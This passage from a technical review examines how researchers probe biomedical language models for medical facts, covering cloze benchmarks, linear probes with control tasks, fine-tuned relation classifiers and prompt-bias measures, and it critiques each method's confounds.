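L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ₚ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ))/τ) ]

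Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ a query, *x*ₚ its correct answer, and *x*ⱼ runs over the queries and answers in the batch. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ, which Meng and colleagues set to 0.03, magnifies small differences between cosines. If a query has a cosine of 0.80 with its own answer and 0.70 with a single competing item, the fraction is about 97% and the penalty is close to zero. The tuning stops after 200 steps and takes less than a minute on two graphics cards.

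After tuning, the program writes each triple as a prompt, such as "Entecavir may prevent ___", and runs it through the model. It also runs the name of every entity in the benchmark through the model. The answers are the entities whose vectors lie nearest to the prompt's vector, so the length of a name no longer matters.

The difference on MedLAMA was large.

| Method | Model | Acc@1 (%) | Acc@10 (%) |
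|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer as text | SciFive-large | 0.55 | 2.03 |
| Filling blanks by confidence | BlueBERT | 0.74 | not reported |
| Averaging over a list | BioBERT | 0.28 | 3.03 |
| Contrastive-Probe | BERT | 1.95 | 6.96 |
| Contrastive-Probe | BioBERT | 3.28 | 15.46 |
| Contrastive-Probe | PubMedBERT | 5.71 | 24.31 |
| Contrastive-Probe | SapBERT | 7.80 | 30.41 |

No older method reached 4% Acc@10. Choosing from a list of entity names cannot alone explain Contrastive-Probe's gain, because the averaging method also chooses from a list. BioBERT scored 3.03% with averaging and 15.46% with Contrastive-Probe.

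SapBERT is PubMedBERT further trained on synonyms from the UMLS. MedLAMA's questions and answers also come from the UMLS, so SapBERT's lead may be partly due to its training on similar names. Further training does not always help. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT further trained on intensive care notes, reached only 8.64%. Such notes record what happened to a patient and seldom explain which gene encodes which protein.

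### Differences between relations and layers

Different models do best on different relations. BlueBERT did best on the relation between a disease and the normal tissue it starts from, while PubMedBERT did best on the relation between a protein and its gene. Meng and colleagues suspect that the training texts explain the difference.

They also removed upper layers of the models and applied Contrastive-Probe to the rest. Removing only the last of the twelve layers did little harm, but removing the last three lowered accuracy considerably. On the relation "is associated morphology of", however, PubMedBERT did best with only its first three layers, scoring above 15%. A typical question asks about "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula", and the answer is "traumatic arteriovenous fistula". Matching words is probably enough to answer it, and lower layers may do this better because their vectors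 stay closer to the words themselves.

Word overlap between the prompt and the answer may also explain why Contrastive-Probe did better on longer answers, while filling in blanks did worse. A longer name gives the search more words to match against the prompt. Contrastive-Probe had no advantage on single-token answers.

### Does the tuning add knowledge or draw it out?

The method changes the model's weights before testing it, so the facts it recalls might come from the tuning. Meng and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning sentences hardly matters. Ten random samples from PubMed gave similar scores, and so did sentences from Wikipedia. The ten thousand sentences are also few compared with the billions of words used in pretraining, and they contain none of the benchmark's questions.

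General BERT and PubMedBERT went through the same kind of tuning, but on the questions that don't give away their answers, General BERT reached an Acc@10 of 3.27% and PubMedBERT reached 21.74%. If the tuning had supplied the knowledge, their scores should have been much closer, so the difference must come mostly from the text they were pretrained on.

The tuning is therefore unlikely to teach medical facts, but it may still teach the model a useful way to guess. It rewards matching the start of a sentence to a plausible ending, and shared words or a shared topic will often be enough for that. Running Contrastive-Probe on a model with random weights, as Zhong and colleagues did for trained prompts, would show how well such matching works without any knowledge. Meng and colleagues report no such test.

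The paper cautions that it stops the tuning after 200 steps for every model, although different models and question sets do best at different points and there is no agreed validation set for choosing when to stop. Some relations also peak earlier than others, so a single stopping point favours some kinds of fact. The paper also cautions that scores vary with the random seed and the sample of sentences. PubMedBERT's Acc@10 had a standard deviation of 1.29 points over ten runs, so the published figures are averages. Differences of about a point between models mean little.

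Contrastive-Probe gives mixed results on BioLAMA. With it, PubMedBERT averages 5.91 / 20.78 (Acc@1 / Acc@5) over the three sources, which is lower than Bio-LM with OptiPrompt on Acc@1 but higher on Acc@5, and it uses no training triples. Most of its advantage comes from Wikidata, where it reached an Acc@5 of 35.14%. Bio-LM scored lower with Contrastive-Probe than with manual prompts (2.43 / 9.34 against 5.72 / 14.03), and so did BioBERT (0.71 / 3.13 against 1.75 / 6.09). These scores were lower even though the comparison favours Contrastive-Probe, which picks from existing names while the other methods had to spell them out. If the tuning reliably retrieved the facts stored in a model, it should not have lost facts that a simple prompt could retrieve. The better method depends on the model and the question set, so a low score with one method is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

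### Newer models

All these scores date from 2021 and 2022. Newer biomedical encoders, the family of models that BERT belongs to, have been trained on far more text and accept longer inputs. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, trained theirs on PubMed abstracts, hospital notes and medical codes with their descriptions. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, used more than 50 billion tokens of biomedical text and 2.8 billion of clinical text. Their model beat the older biomedical models at classifying documents and labeling terms in text. Neither team tested its model on medical triples, and nobody seems to have run BioLAMA or MedLAMA on either model since, so it is unknown whether the models learned more facts from the extra text.

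Most recent work on medical triples tests large language models, which generate text and can answer a question directly. In *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 models judge whether statements were true or false. The statements were based on triples from MedLAMA and from DiseK, a database covering 1,000 common diseases. Their method, PretexEval, writes each triple as a logical formula and derives variants of it. It can reverse the direction of the relation ("disease B may be treated by drug A"), apply the fact to a patient, or negate it, and combining these changes gives eight versions of each fact. A template turns each version into a sentence, and a language model rewords it.

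Guessing scores 50%. On MedLAMA's facts, GPT-4o scored 85.8% when the statements came directly from a template and 81.7% on the eight versions, though on a sample of only 200 triples. Llama3-70B fell from 86.6% to 76.9%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 82.1% to 66.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully mastered the facts, but part of the drop may have other causes. Negation lowered scores more than reversing the direction did, and a model can encode a fact yet misjudge a negated sentence. One variant also changes the meaning, since "drug A may treat disease B" becomes "drug A may cure" the patient.

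*MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on mental health facts from PrimeKG, a public database that links diseases, drugs and genes. GPT-5.2 correctly named an entity's type, such as drug or disease, 98% of the time. It scored 63.35% when deciding whether a triple was in the database, where guessing gives 50%. Given a drug and a disease, it correctly identified the drug as indicated, contraindicated, used off-label or unrelated in 58.63% of cases.

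The low fact-checking scores don't necessarily reflect missing knowledge. The statements labeled false are altered triples that do not appear in the part of PrimeKG that the team used, so some of them may be true. The five GPT models in the test all scored between 62.5% and 64.4%, although they differ considerably in size and age. Errors in the answer key could explain this narrow range by limiting how high any model could score. Liu and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with the database, not clinical safety.

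A true/false score cannot replace a cloze score, because a model that recognizes a correct statement may still be unable to produce the answer. Whether a failed answer means a missing fact is also a question for newer models. For general facts, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests separately whether a model can complete a fact inside the original source text and whether it can answer questions about it without that text, and argues that recall is the bottleneck. Nobody seems to have tested these separately for the facts in BioLAMA or MedLAMA.

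## Training a classifier on the model's internal vectors

A cloze prompt tests only what a model can write into a blank. Researchers can also directly test the vectors that the model computes for each token before it writes anything. They take words with known labels, such as a list of drugs and genes, collect the model's vector for each, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier can then tell apart drugs and genes that were not in its training data, the vectors must contain information that separates the two. This kind of probe does not need an output layer or a guess at the length of the answer.

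Most studies use a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier. For a vector *x*, it computes one score per label,

scores = *Wx* + *b*

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. A name that splits into several pieces, as tamoxifen does in BioBERT, has several vectors, so the researcher averages them.

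Keeping the weights fixed can change which model scores higher. *Probing Biomedical Embeddings from Language Models* (Jin, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) compared BioBERT with BioELMo, a biomedical version of an older network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The task was to decide whether one statement about a patient follows from another, which often requires knowing, for example, that antibiotics treat infections. When each model had its best setup, which for BioBERT included fine-tuning (further training of the whole network on the task), BioBERT scored 81.7% and BioELMo 78.2%. With fixed vectors and only a small classifier on top, BioELMo scored 75.5% and BioBERT 73.8%. A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what its vectors held beforehand and what the extra training added.

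### Checking what the probe itself can learn

A probe also goes through training, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the label of each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

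selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could memorize almost any labeling, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the vectors encode.

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a random-label task is pure memorization, which does not resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length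 of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, so a probe that memorizes needs a longer message. Selectivity nevertheless remains common, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to check a probe.

A complexity penalty is another safeguard. It adds a term to the training loss that discourages the probe from using large weights in many directions:

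L = −Σᵢ log P(correct label of *i* | *x*ᵢ) + λ‖*W*‖∗

Here ‖*W*‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of *W*. Each singular value measures how strongly the probe responds along one direction in the space of vectors. A probe that sorts names into four types has at most four singular values, even if the vectors have 768 numbers. A larger λ forces the probe to rely on fewer or weaker directions. Researchers can train probes with different values of λ to check whether one model beats another at every level of probe complexity or only when the probe is complex.

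### Can the vectors tell a drug from a gene?

Wysocki and colleagues used both safeguards in the most detailed study of this kind on biomedical models. Their facts came from CIViC, a public database in which volunteers and experts record how genetic changes in tumors affect treatment. A typical entry is that lung cancers with the T790M variant of the EGFR gene resist the drug erlotinib. The team used linear probes only to test whether a vector reveals what type of thing a name refers to, for example that T790M is a variant. They used fine-tuned classifiers to test relations, such as whether T790M belongs to EGFR.

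They put the names into template sentences and ran these through BERT, BioBERT, BioMegatron, and the copies of BioBERT and BioMegatron they had fine-tuned on the relation tasks. For each model, they trained 50 linear probes with random penalties, each alongside a control probe trained on random labels. Selectivity was generally positive, so the probes did more than memorize. Fine-tuning made the types so much harder to read from BioBERT's vectors that probes did better even on general BERT's. BioMegatron's vectors changed much less.

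Clustering the vectors without labels gave similar results. On the sentences about pairs, the most common type made up 94% of the average BioBERT cluster before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The clusters did not separate true pairs from false ones. On average, 57% of a cluster had the same truth label, when half of all pairs were true.

Even the result about types is less impressive than it looks, because a name's position in the templates helps reveal its type. In the second relation task, every sentence has the form "[variant] of [gene] identified in [disease] is associated with [drug]", so a probe that used only a name's position would get every type right. In the first task, drugs always come first and genes always come second, while variants can take either place. Given the mix of test pairs, a probe that used only position would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 38% for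 always giving the most common type. BERT-style vectors carry information about position and neighboring words, so the probes could have used this shortcut.

The random-label control cannot detect the shortcut, since knowing a name's position doesn't help predict random labels. Work on reasoning models offers a better control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states lead to a right answer. Because early states do so more often than late ones, one of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes outperformed it. On the four-part cancer sentences, shuffling within positions would change nothing, because every name in a given position has the same type, so the control would match the real probe and selectivity would be zero. Running each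 name through the model on its own would remove the problem.

### Can a fine-tuned model recognize a true relation?

The first relation task was to classify pairs as true or false. Wysocki and colleagues took drug-variant, drug-gene and variant-gene pairs from CIViC and made an equal number of false pairs by combining names at random, leaving out combinations already in the database. They wrote each pair as a sentence, such as "[drug] is associated with [gene]", and fine-tuned BioBERT and BioMegatron to classify it.

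The baseline was a nearest-neighbour classifier that had not been trained on any text. It represents each name as a list of zeros with a single 1, which identifies the name but carries no information about its meaning. To classify a new pair, it finds the most similar training pairs, those that share a drug or a gene with it, and assigns their majority label. If most training pairs with erlotinib were true, it will tend to label a new pair with erlotinib as true.

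That strategy works well when some names appear almost only in true pairs, so the team also made a balanced test set. They called a name unbalanced if more than 70% or fewer than 30% of its training pairs were true. They kept a test pair only if both names were balanced, or if one was unbalanced towards true and the other towards false. This left 38% of the drug-variant pairs, 53% of the drug-gene pairs and 49% of the variant-gene pairs.

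The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random true pair above a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last three rows are for the second task, deciding whether a combination of variant, gene, disease and drug means that the tumor responds to the drug or resists it.

| Task | Classifier | Full test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
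| Drug-variant | Nearest neighbour | 0.771 | 0.486 |
| | BioBERT | 0.834 | 0.590 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.847 | 0.642 |
| Drug-gene | Nearest neighbour | 0.705 | 0.492 |
| | BioBERT | 0.743 | 0.544 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.722 | 0.572 |
| Variant-gene | Nearest neighbour | 0.683 | 0.434 |
| | BioBERT | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.828 | 0.671 |
| Response or resistance | Nearest neighbour | 0.878 | 0.753 |
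| | BioBERT | 0.898 | 0.806 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.905 | 0.826 |

BioBERT's score of 0.834 on the full test set of drug-variant pairs overstates its knowledge of cancer drugs. A classifier with no pretraining on text reaches 0.771, and BioBERT drops to 0.590 on the balanced set. For drug-gene pairs, its performance is close to chance.

The models still outperformed the baseline on every balanced set, so pretraining contributed something. The lead is largest for variant-gene pairs, but some of it probably comes from variant names that contain the gene's name. Many variants in CIViC are fusions of two genes, such as ETV6-NTRK2. BioBERT grouped 19 variant-gene pairs, most of them fusions, in one cluster and gave each a probability above 96% of being true. Three were false, including the pairing of ETV6-NTRK2 with a different gene, NTRK1.

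The balanced scores may also be a little too low. The baseline fell below 0.5 on all three kinds of pair and averaged between 0.41 and 0.44 in repeated splits of the data. A classifier with no information should score about 0.5, so balancing seems to leave pairs for which a name's record in the training data is slightly misleading. Fine-tuned models that relied on the same record would also score lower.

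### Popular drugs

The errors on individual pairs show how strong this reliance was. In the drug-variant task, BioBERT's error was below 0.1 on true pairs if the drug had appeared in 15 true pairs during training, but above 0.7 on false pairs with the same drugs. It had learned to classify almost any pair with these drugs as true. Across all drugs, the rank correlation between BioBERT's error and the drug's number of training pairs was −0.75 for true pairs and 0.73 for false ones. BioMegatron's correlations were similar (−0.69 and 0.68).

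The way the team made false pairs probably caused much of this. If every drug had about the same chance of appearing in a false pair, popular drugs, which have many true pairs, would have had mostly true pairs and obscure drugs mostly false ones. Giving each drug as many false pairs as true ones would have removed the pattern before training. Wysocki and colleagues balanced only the test set, because balancing the training set by dropping pairs would have left too little data.

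### Strong evidence does not help

CIViC grades its entries by level of evidence, so the team could also check whether models do better on well-supported facts. They found no correlation between evidence level and accuracy in the second task. BioBERT's AUC was 0.683 on relations with clinical evidence and 0.812 on those with only preclinical evidence, such as experiments on cells or animals.

They then picked the 16 relations in the balanced set with the strongest support. On these, BioBERT scored 0.75 and BioMegatron 0.78, no better than on the whole set, and the baseline also scored 0.75. BioBERT was badly wrong about the effect of the PDCD4 gene on lung cancer's response to the drug paclitaxel, with an error of 0.954.

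Sixteen relations are enough to rule out near-perfect performance on well-supported facts, but they can show little else. Six describe resistance and ten describe a response, so the AUC is based on only 60 pairs, and BioBERT's score is lower than on the full balanced set by the equivalent of three or four pairs. CIViC's grades also measure how convincing a study is, and a convincing study may have few citations. Popular facts could therefore still be easier for a model, even if well-supported ones are not.

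### Where the bias comes from

Wysocki and colleagues conclude that transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, are biased toward more frequent statements. Their data show this clearly for the fine-tuned classifiers, but it is much less clear that the bias existed before fine-tuning.

Counts of pairs in the fine-tuning data predict BioBERT's errors. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which was not trained on PubMed abstracts, gets most of its score from the same counts. The team also found that a drug with more evidence items in CIViC was more likely to be labelled true, and attributed this to how often a fact appears in the literature. But a drug with many evidence items usually has many true pairs as well, so the pair counts could also explain this result.

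Drugs that appear often in CIViC presumably appear often in PubMed too, so pretraining could well have added to the bias. Testing this would require comparing drugs that have the same record in the fine-tuning data but differ in how many papers mention them. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that fine-tuned models reproduce the imbalances of a small database, but weak evidence that the pretrained models favor common facts.

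An earlier benchmark avoided part of this problem. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge*, Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2021) gave fine-tuned models a sentence about a patient and the name of a disease, and asked whether the patient has it. For each disease they tested, they removed every training example that mentioned it, so the model could not have learned about the disease from the fine-tuning data. They also paired each correct disease with up to ten similar but incorrect ones.

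Their first version had another leak. The sentences saying that the patient has a disease were worded differently for different kinds of disease, and ClinicalBERT did as well without the patient's details as with them. On questions about treatments, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65 without the details and 64 with them. After the team cut each of these sentences down to the disease's name, the scores were 29 without the details and 60 with them. Always answering yes would score about 17. The team attributes the 12 points between 17 and 29 to a preference for frequent diseases over rare ones. Since the tested disease never appears in training, some of this preference may come from pretraining, though the effect is small.

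After the leaks were removed, the models did poorly. On questions that go from symptoms to a disease, all four models had an average F1 between 47 and 51, and general BERT scored slightly higher than the three trained on scientific or clinical text. When the team used randomly chosen diseases as the wrong answers instead, scores rose and ClinicalBERT scored highest on the symptom questions. Wysocki and colleagues also used random wrong answers, which make a test easier and can change which model scores highest.

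### Relations stated in the text

Some relation probes test whether a model can recognize a relation in a sentence it is given, rather than recall it from training. For *Enhancing Biomedical Knowledge Discovery for Diseases*, Theodoropoulos, Coman and colleagues (2024) had medical experts label pairs of terms in about 1,200 sentences from abstracts on Rett syndrome and Alzheimer's disease, according to whether the sentence connects the two terms. For the Rett sentences, a linear classifier on fixed vectors from BiomedBERT (the newer name of PubMedBERT) worked best on the tenth and eleventh of the model's twelve layers. The strongest signal was the attention between the two terms in the last layer, meaning how heavily the network weighted one term when computing the other's vector.

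A model could do this without knowing anything about Rett syndrome, since the sentence contains the answer. The errors of the team's fully trained classifiers are more informative. When they wrongly assigned a relation to two unrelated terms in a Rett sentence, they chose "complex", meaning a connection that is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, about nine times out of ten. The team describes this as a bias towards linking terms that appear together.

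### Probing larger models

Researchers now use the same methods on large language models. Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, ran drug names through Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and converted the resulting vectors into 131,072 features, which are meant to be easier to interpret and are mostly zero for any one name. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to predict whether a drug causes a given harm. Its AUC was 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attacks and 0.963 for gastrointestinal bleeding. Asking the model for a yes-or-no answer did significantly worse on all of these except liver injury.

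This suggests that the vectors hold more than the model's answers reveal, but the probe may be picking up drug families rather than individual facts. Many anti-inflammatory painkillers cause stomach bleeding, for example, so a probe trained on a few of them can get the others right by recognizing the family. The team shuffled the labels to check that the scores were not due to chance, but a probe that relied on drug families would also pass that test. Keeping whole drug families out of the training data would be a stricter test.

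In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) report probes that distinguish drug groups almost perfectly, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate certain receptors, from alpha-antagonists, which block them. The probes worked on the sum of the vectors for the tokens in the group's name, even before the model's first layer. The team concludes that the meaning of the groups is already present at that stage. A simpler explanation is that each probe only had to tell two phrases apart. Before the first layer, a model has only looked up a stored vector for each token, so any two phrases with different tokens would give different sums, whatever they mean.

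A stricter test of a probe is to train it on one dataset and evaluate it on another. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes on four language models that predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. Rewriting the questions in another style, such as a clinical note, lowered the AUC by about 0.10, and switching to other medical specialties lowered it by about 0.03. Switching to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another, and differences in question format did not explain the drop. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes partly learned the structure of their training dataset. The probes also did no better than the model's own probability of answering "yes" when asked if the answer was correct.

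## Testing whether the answer depends on the subject

A model can also answer a cloze prompt without using the subject. Sung and colleagues saw signs of this in the top five symptoms Bio-LM gave for each of four unusual growths.

| Growth | Bio-LM's top five symptoms |
|---|---|
| Pituicytoma, a tumor near the pituitary gland | headache, headaches, pain, bone pain, pain and bleeding |
| Intravascular fasciitis, a benign growth in a blood vessel | pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, swelling, edema |
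| Microfollicular adenoma, a benign thyroid tumor | headache, epistaxis (nosebleed), pruritus, itching, flushing |
| Parosteal osteosarcoma, a bone cancer | pain, bone pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, pain and bleeding |

Every first answer is "pain" or "headache". These are reasonable guesses, but someone could have made most of them knowing only that each name meant some kind of growth.

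The answers about chemicals repeat even more. For all four chemicals in the examples on protein activity, Bio-LM ranked the estrogen receptor ESR1 first and NR1I2 second. When asked which diseases are associated with exposure to a substance, it gave the same five (hypertension, cancer, asthma, hepatitis and diabetes) for two antibiotics and a hormone by-product, in a different order each time.

Other relations look better. Bio-LM's predicted drugs for influenza included zanamivir, peramivir and oseltamivir, and those for tremor included botulinum toxin and diazepam, so the subject clearly mattered there. But Sung and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so judging the models as a whole requires a measurement. The examples also all come from OptiPrompt's trained prompts, which can become biased toward certain answers through their training triples.

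### The prompt-bias test

The test compares a model's answers with the subject present and with the subject hidden. Sung and colleagues ran it separately for each relation:

1. Ask every question in the relation and record the model's first answer. If "pain" comes first for 20 of 100 diseases, its share is 20%.
2. Put a placeholder where the subject was, as in "___ has symptoms such as ___", and record the probability the model gives each answer.
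3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

With *aᵢ* for the share of answer *i* when the subject is present, *mᵢ* for its probability when the subject is hidden, and a bar for the average of a list, the correlation is

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² )

Here is an invented example with two models that give the same probabilities when the subject is hidden.

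| Answer | Subject hidden | Model A, subject present | Model B, subject present |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 55% | 50% | 20% |
| headache | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| fever | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| rash | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Correlation with hidden | | 0.985 | −0.42 |

Every column averages 25, so the hidden column's deviations from its average are 30, 0, −10 and −20, and model A's are 25, 5, −10 and −20. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1,250, and dividing that by √(1,400 × 1,150) gives a correlation of 0.985. For model B, the products add up to −250 and the divisor is √(1,400 × 250), so the correlation is −0.42.

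Model A seems to have barely used the disease's name. Model B's answers changed with the subject, but not necessarily for the better, since it could be predicting "rash" at random.

The scale can also mislead, because one list counts first answers and the other holds probabilities. In this example, a model that answered "pain" for every disease would score 0.93, lower than model A, even though model A varies its answers. Small differences in prompt bias therefore mean little.

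All three language models in BioLAMA had correlations above 0.6, with BERT's the highest. The search tool BEST had a lower one, as expected, because it looks up documents that mention the subject. Accuracy also suggests that the language models repeat answers regardless of the subject. On two of the three sources, the CTD and the UMLS, every language model scored below the majority baseline, which always gives the database's most common answer.

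### Why a steady score can be a bad sign

Sung and colleagues also tested whether a model recognizes a disease by its other names, such as "joint inflammation" for arthritis. They made ten copies of the questions, replaced each subject with a randomly chosen synonym, and scored the model on each copy. Synonym variance is the standard deviation of the ten Acc@5 scores, so a low value should mean that the model recognizes a disease whichever name is used.

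The language models had lower synonym variance than BEST, and BERT had the lowest. But a model that ignored the subject would have a synonym variance of zero, because it would give the same answers whichever synonym was used. BERT also had the highest prompt bias, so Sung and colleagues conclude that it is highly biased and not aware of synonyms.

BERT's low score is another reason it varies so little. With trained prompts, its Acc@5 was only about a third of Bio-LM's. If each answer were right or wrong by chance, BERT's score would vary only about 60% as much as Bio-LM's. The measure can also miss real changes because it depends only on the total number of correct answers. If fifty answers turn from right to wrong under a new set of names and fifty others turn from wrong to right, the score does not change.

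### When the true answers are skewed

A high correlation does not prove that a model is guessing. Suppose that each of 100 diseases has one correct symptom, which is pain for 50 of them, headache for 30, fever for 15 and rash for 5. A model that got every disease right would have the same shares as model A, and so a prompt bias of 0.985. A model that assigned the same answers to the diseases at random would also get 0.985, but only about 37% of its answers would be right. The two scores match because the test uses only the total for each answer, not which diseases received it.

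The objection is weaker for BioLAMA than for most question sets, because Sung and colleagues reduced the share of the most frequent objects. A perfect model's answers would therefore be well spread across objects. They would still favor the common objects somewhat, and the answers to a prompt without a subject might too.

A better control is to change the true answers and see whether the model's answers change with them. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, which also introduced the prompt-bias test, did this for general facts. It built WIKI-UNI, a set with LAMA's 41 relations in which every object of a relation is correct for the same number of subjects, and tested the larger BERT on LAMA and WIKI-UNI with handwritten prompts.

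| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Right answer ranked first | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT's answers hardly changed between the two sets. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its answers to the two sets was above 0.8, and its WIKI-UNI answers had a correlation above 0.6 with those it gave when the subject was hidden. A skewed answer key cannot explain this, since the correct answers in WIKI-UNI are evenly distributed. The researchers describe the process as guided guessing, in which the prompt sets a pool of likely answers and the subject moderately influences which one BERT chooses.

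The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Part of it must come from losing lucky guesses, but balancing the answers also requires more questions with obscure answers, which are harder anyway. Wiland and colleagues point out that WIKI-UNI is also uneven across relations, with seven of its 41 relations supplying more than half of its questions.

The same study shows that a prompt can score well for the wrong reason. For the place where someone worked, "used to work in" retrieved 11.0% of LAMA's answers and "was born in" retrieved 40.3%. "Was born in" expresses a different relation, but when the subject is hidden, the distribution of its answers is much closer to that of the workplaces in LAMA. For citizenship, "returned to" scored 43.6% and "is ___ citizen" scored 0%, though the latter is also ungrammatical when a country's name fills the blank.

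### Three more ways to bias a score

Hiding the subject tests for only one kind of bias. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, used 32 LAMA relations to look for things other than a model's knowledge that can change its score, and found three biases.

Prompt preference bias arises because each model does better with wording that resembles its training text, so two templates with the same meaning can give very different scores. On the relation for the languages a person speaks, the larger BERT scored from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the template. The ranking of the four main models also changed with the template in 31 of the 32 relations. A paper that reports one template per relation could therefore name a different best model if it used different templates.

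Instance verbalization bias comes from the choice of name for the subject. BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America". When the team tried up to five names for each subject, each of the four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40% of the facts on average. Unlike synonym variance, this measure compares individual answers, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. Answers can depend little on the subject and still change easily with its name, because under guided guessing a new name can move the choice from one favored answer to another.

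Sample disparity bias comes from the training text. LAMA's facts come from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia while GPT-2 was not. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences. When all the sentences came from the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts, the larger BERT's score rose from 39.1% to 42.5% and the medium-sized GPT-2's from 22.6% to 33.1%, which narrowed the gap from 16.5 points to 9.4. When they all came from general web text, BERT's score fell to 33.1%.

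For medicine, whether this counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to choose a model to query, the one that learned more is better, whatever the reason. But BioLAMA can't show whether Bio-LM's design stores facts better than BERT's, because the two models were also trained on different text.

Cao and colleagues propose averaging. In place of one template and one name, they sample several of each and weight them equally:

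score(model, relation) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · score(model, relation, p, x)

Here *p* is a template, *x* is a way of naming the entities, and P(p, x) is the weight of each combination. To test the method, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common overall ranking came up in 5.5% of runs with randomly chosen templates and names, 25.5% with LAMA's own templates and names, and 68.5% with averaging.

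Averaging over wordings makes the ranking more stable but doesn't show that it is right. If every template for a relation favors the same few answers, so will their average. Averaging also doesn't change which facts were in the model's training data, and the equal weights are an assumption, as the team says. Still, the method would suit medical questions well, since the UMLS already lists many names for each disease.

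### Questions without templates

If repeated wording causes repeated answers, one remedy is to vary it. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) did this in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* by hiding words in naturally occurring sentences, so that nearly every question had its own wording. They tested 16 models on ten question sets, two of which cover the same general facts both as templates and as sentences from Wikipedia.

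The models did better on the sentences than on the templates. Their average Acc@1 rose from 2.5% to 9.4% on one of the paired sets and from 11% to 21% on the other. On the second set, the larger BERT scored 30% with templates. Its score on the sentences is 56% in the paper's results table but 72% in the paper's text.

The models also repeated the same answers less often. When the team turned the sentences back into templates, one ClinicalBERT variant gave its most common answer about 40% more often. Shaier and colleagues link this repetition to the ESR1 answers in BioLAMA and report that models that repeat answers less often score much better.

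Higher scores on natural sentences don't show that the templates understated what BERT knows. A natural sentence usually contains more clues than a template, and BERT may have seen the same Wikipedia sentence in training. Answers may also vary just because the sentences vary, even if the model relies no more on the subject. Hiding the subject in the natural sentences as well would test whether the answers depend on it.

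The team's biomedical set, LIPID, avoids sentences the models saw in training. It has 88,666 sentences from PubMed abstracts submitted after December 2021, when the newest of the biomedical models came out, each with the name of a gene or chemical hidden. The models averaged 12% on genes and 18% on chemicals, against 0.2% on BioLAMA's CTD questions and 1.1% on its Wikidata questions. The sets cover different facts, though, and some of LIPID's sentences contain strong clues. One hides the name of the gene on chromosome 21 that encodes the amyloid precursor protein, and the answer, APP, is the protein's initials. PubMedBERT came first on all four biomedical sets, regardless of format.

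### Made-up subjects

A prompt with two blanks is unusual, so the model's answer may differ from its default answer for an unfamiliar name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used invented names instead. No model can have memorized a fact about a person who does not exist, so a confident answer must come from a shortcut, such as the sound of the name or the wording of the prompt. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question.

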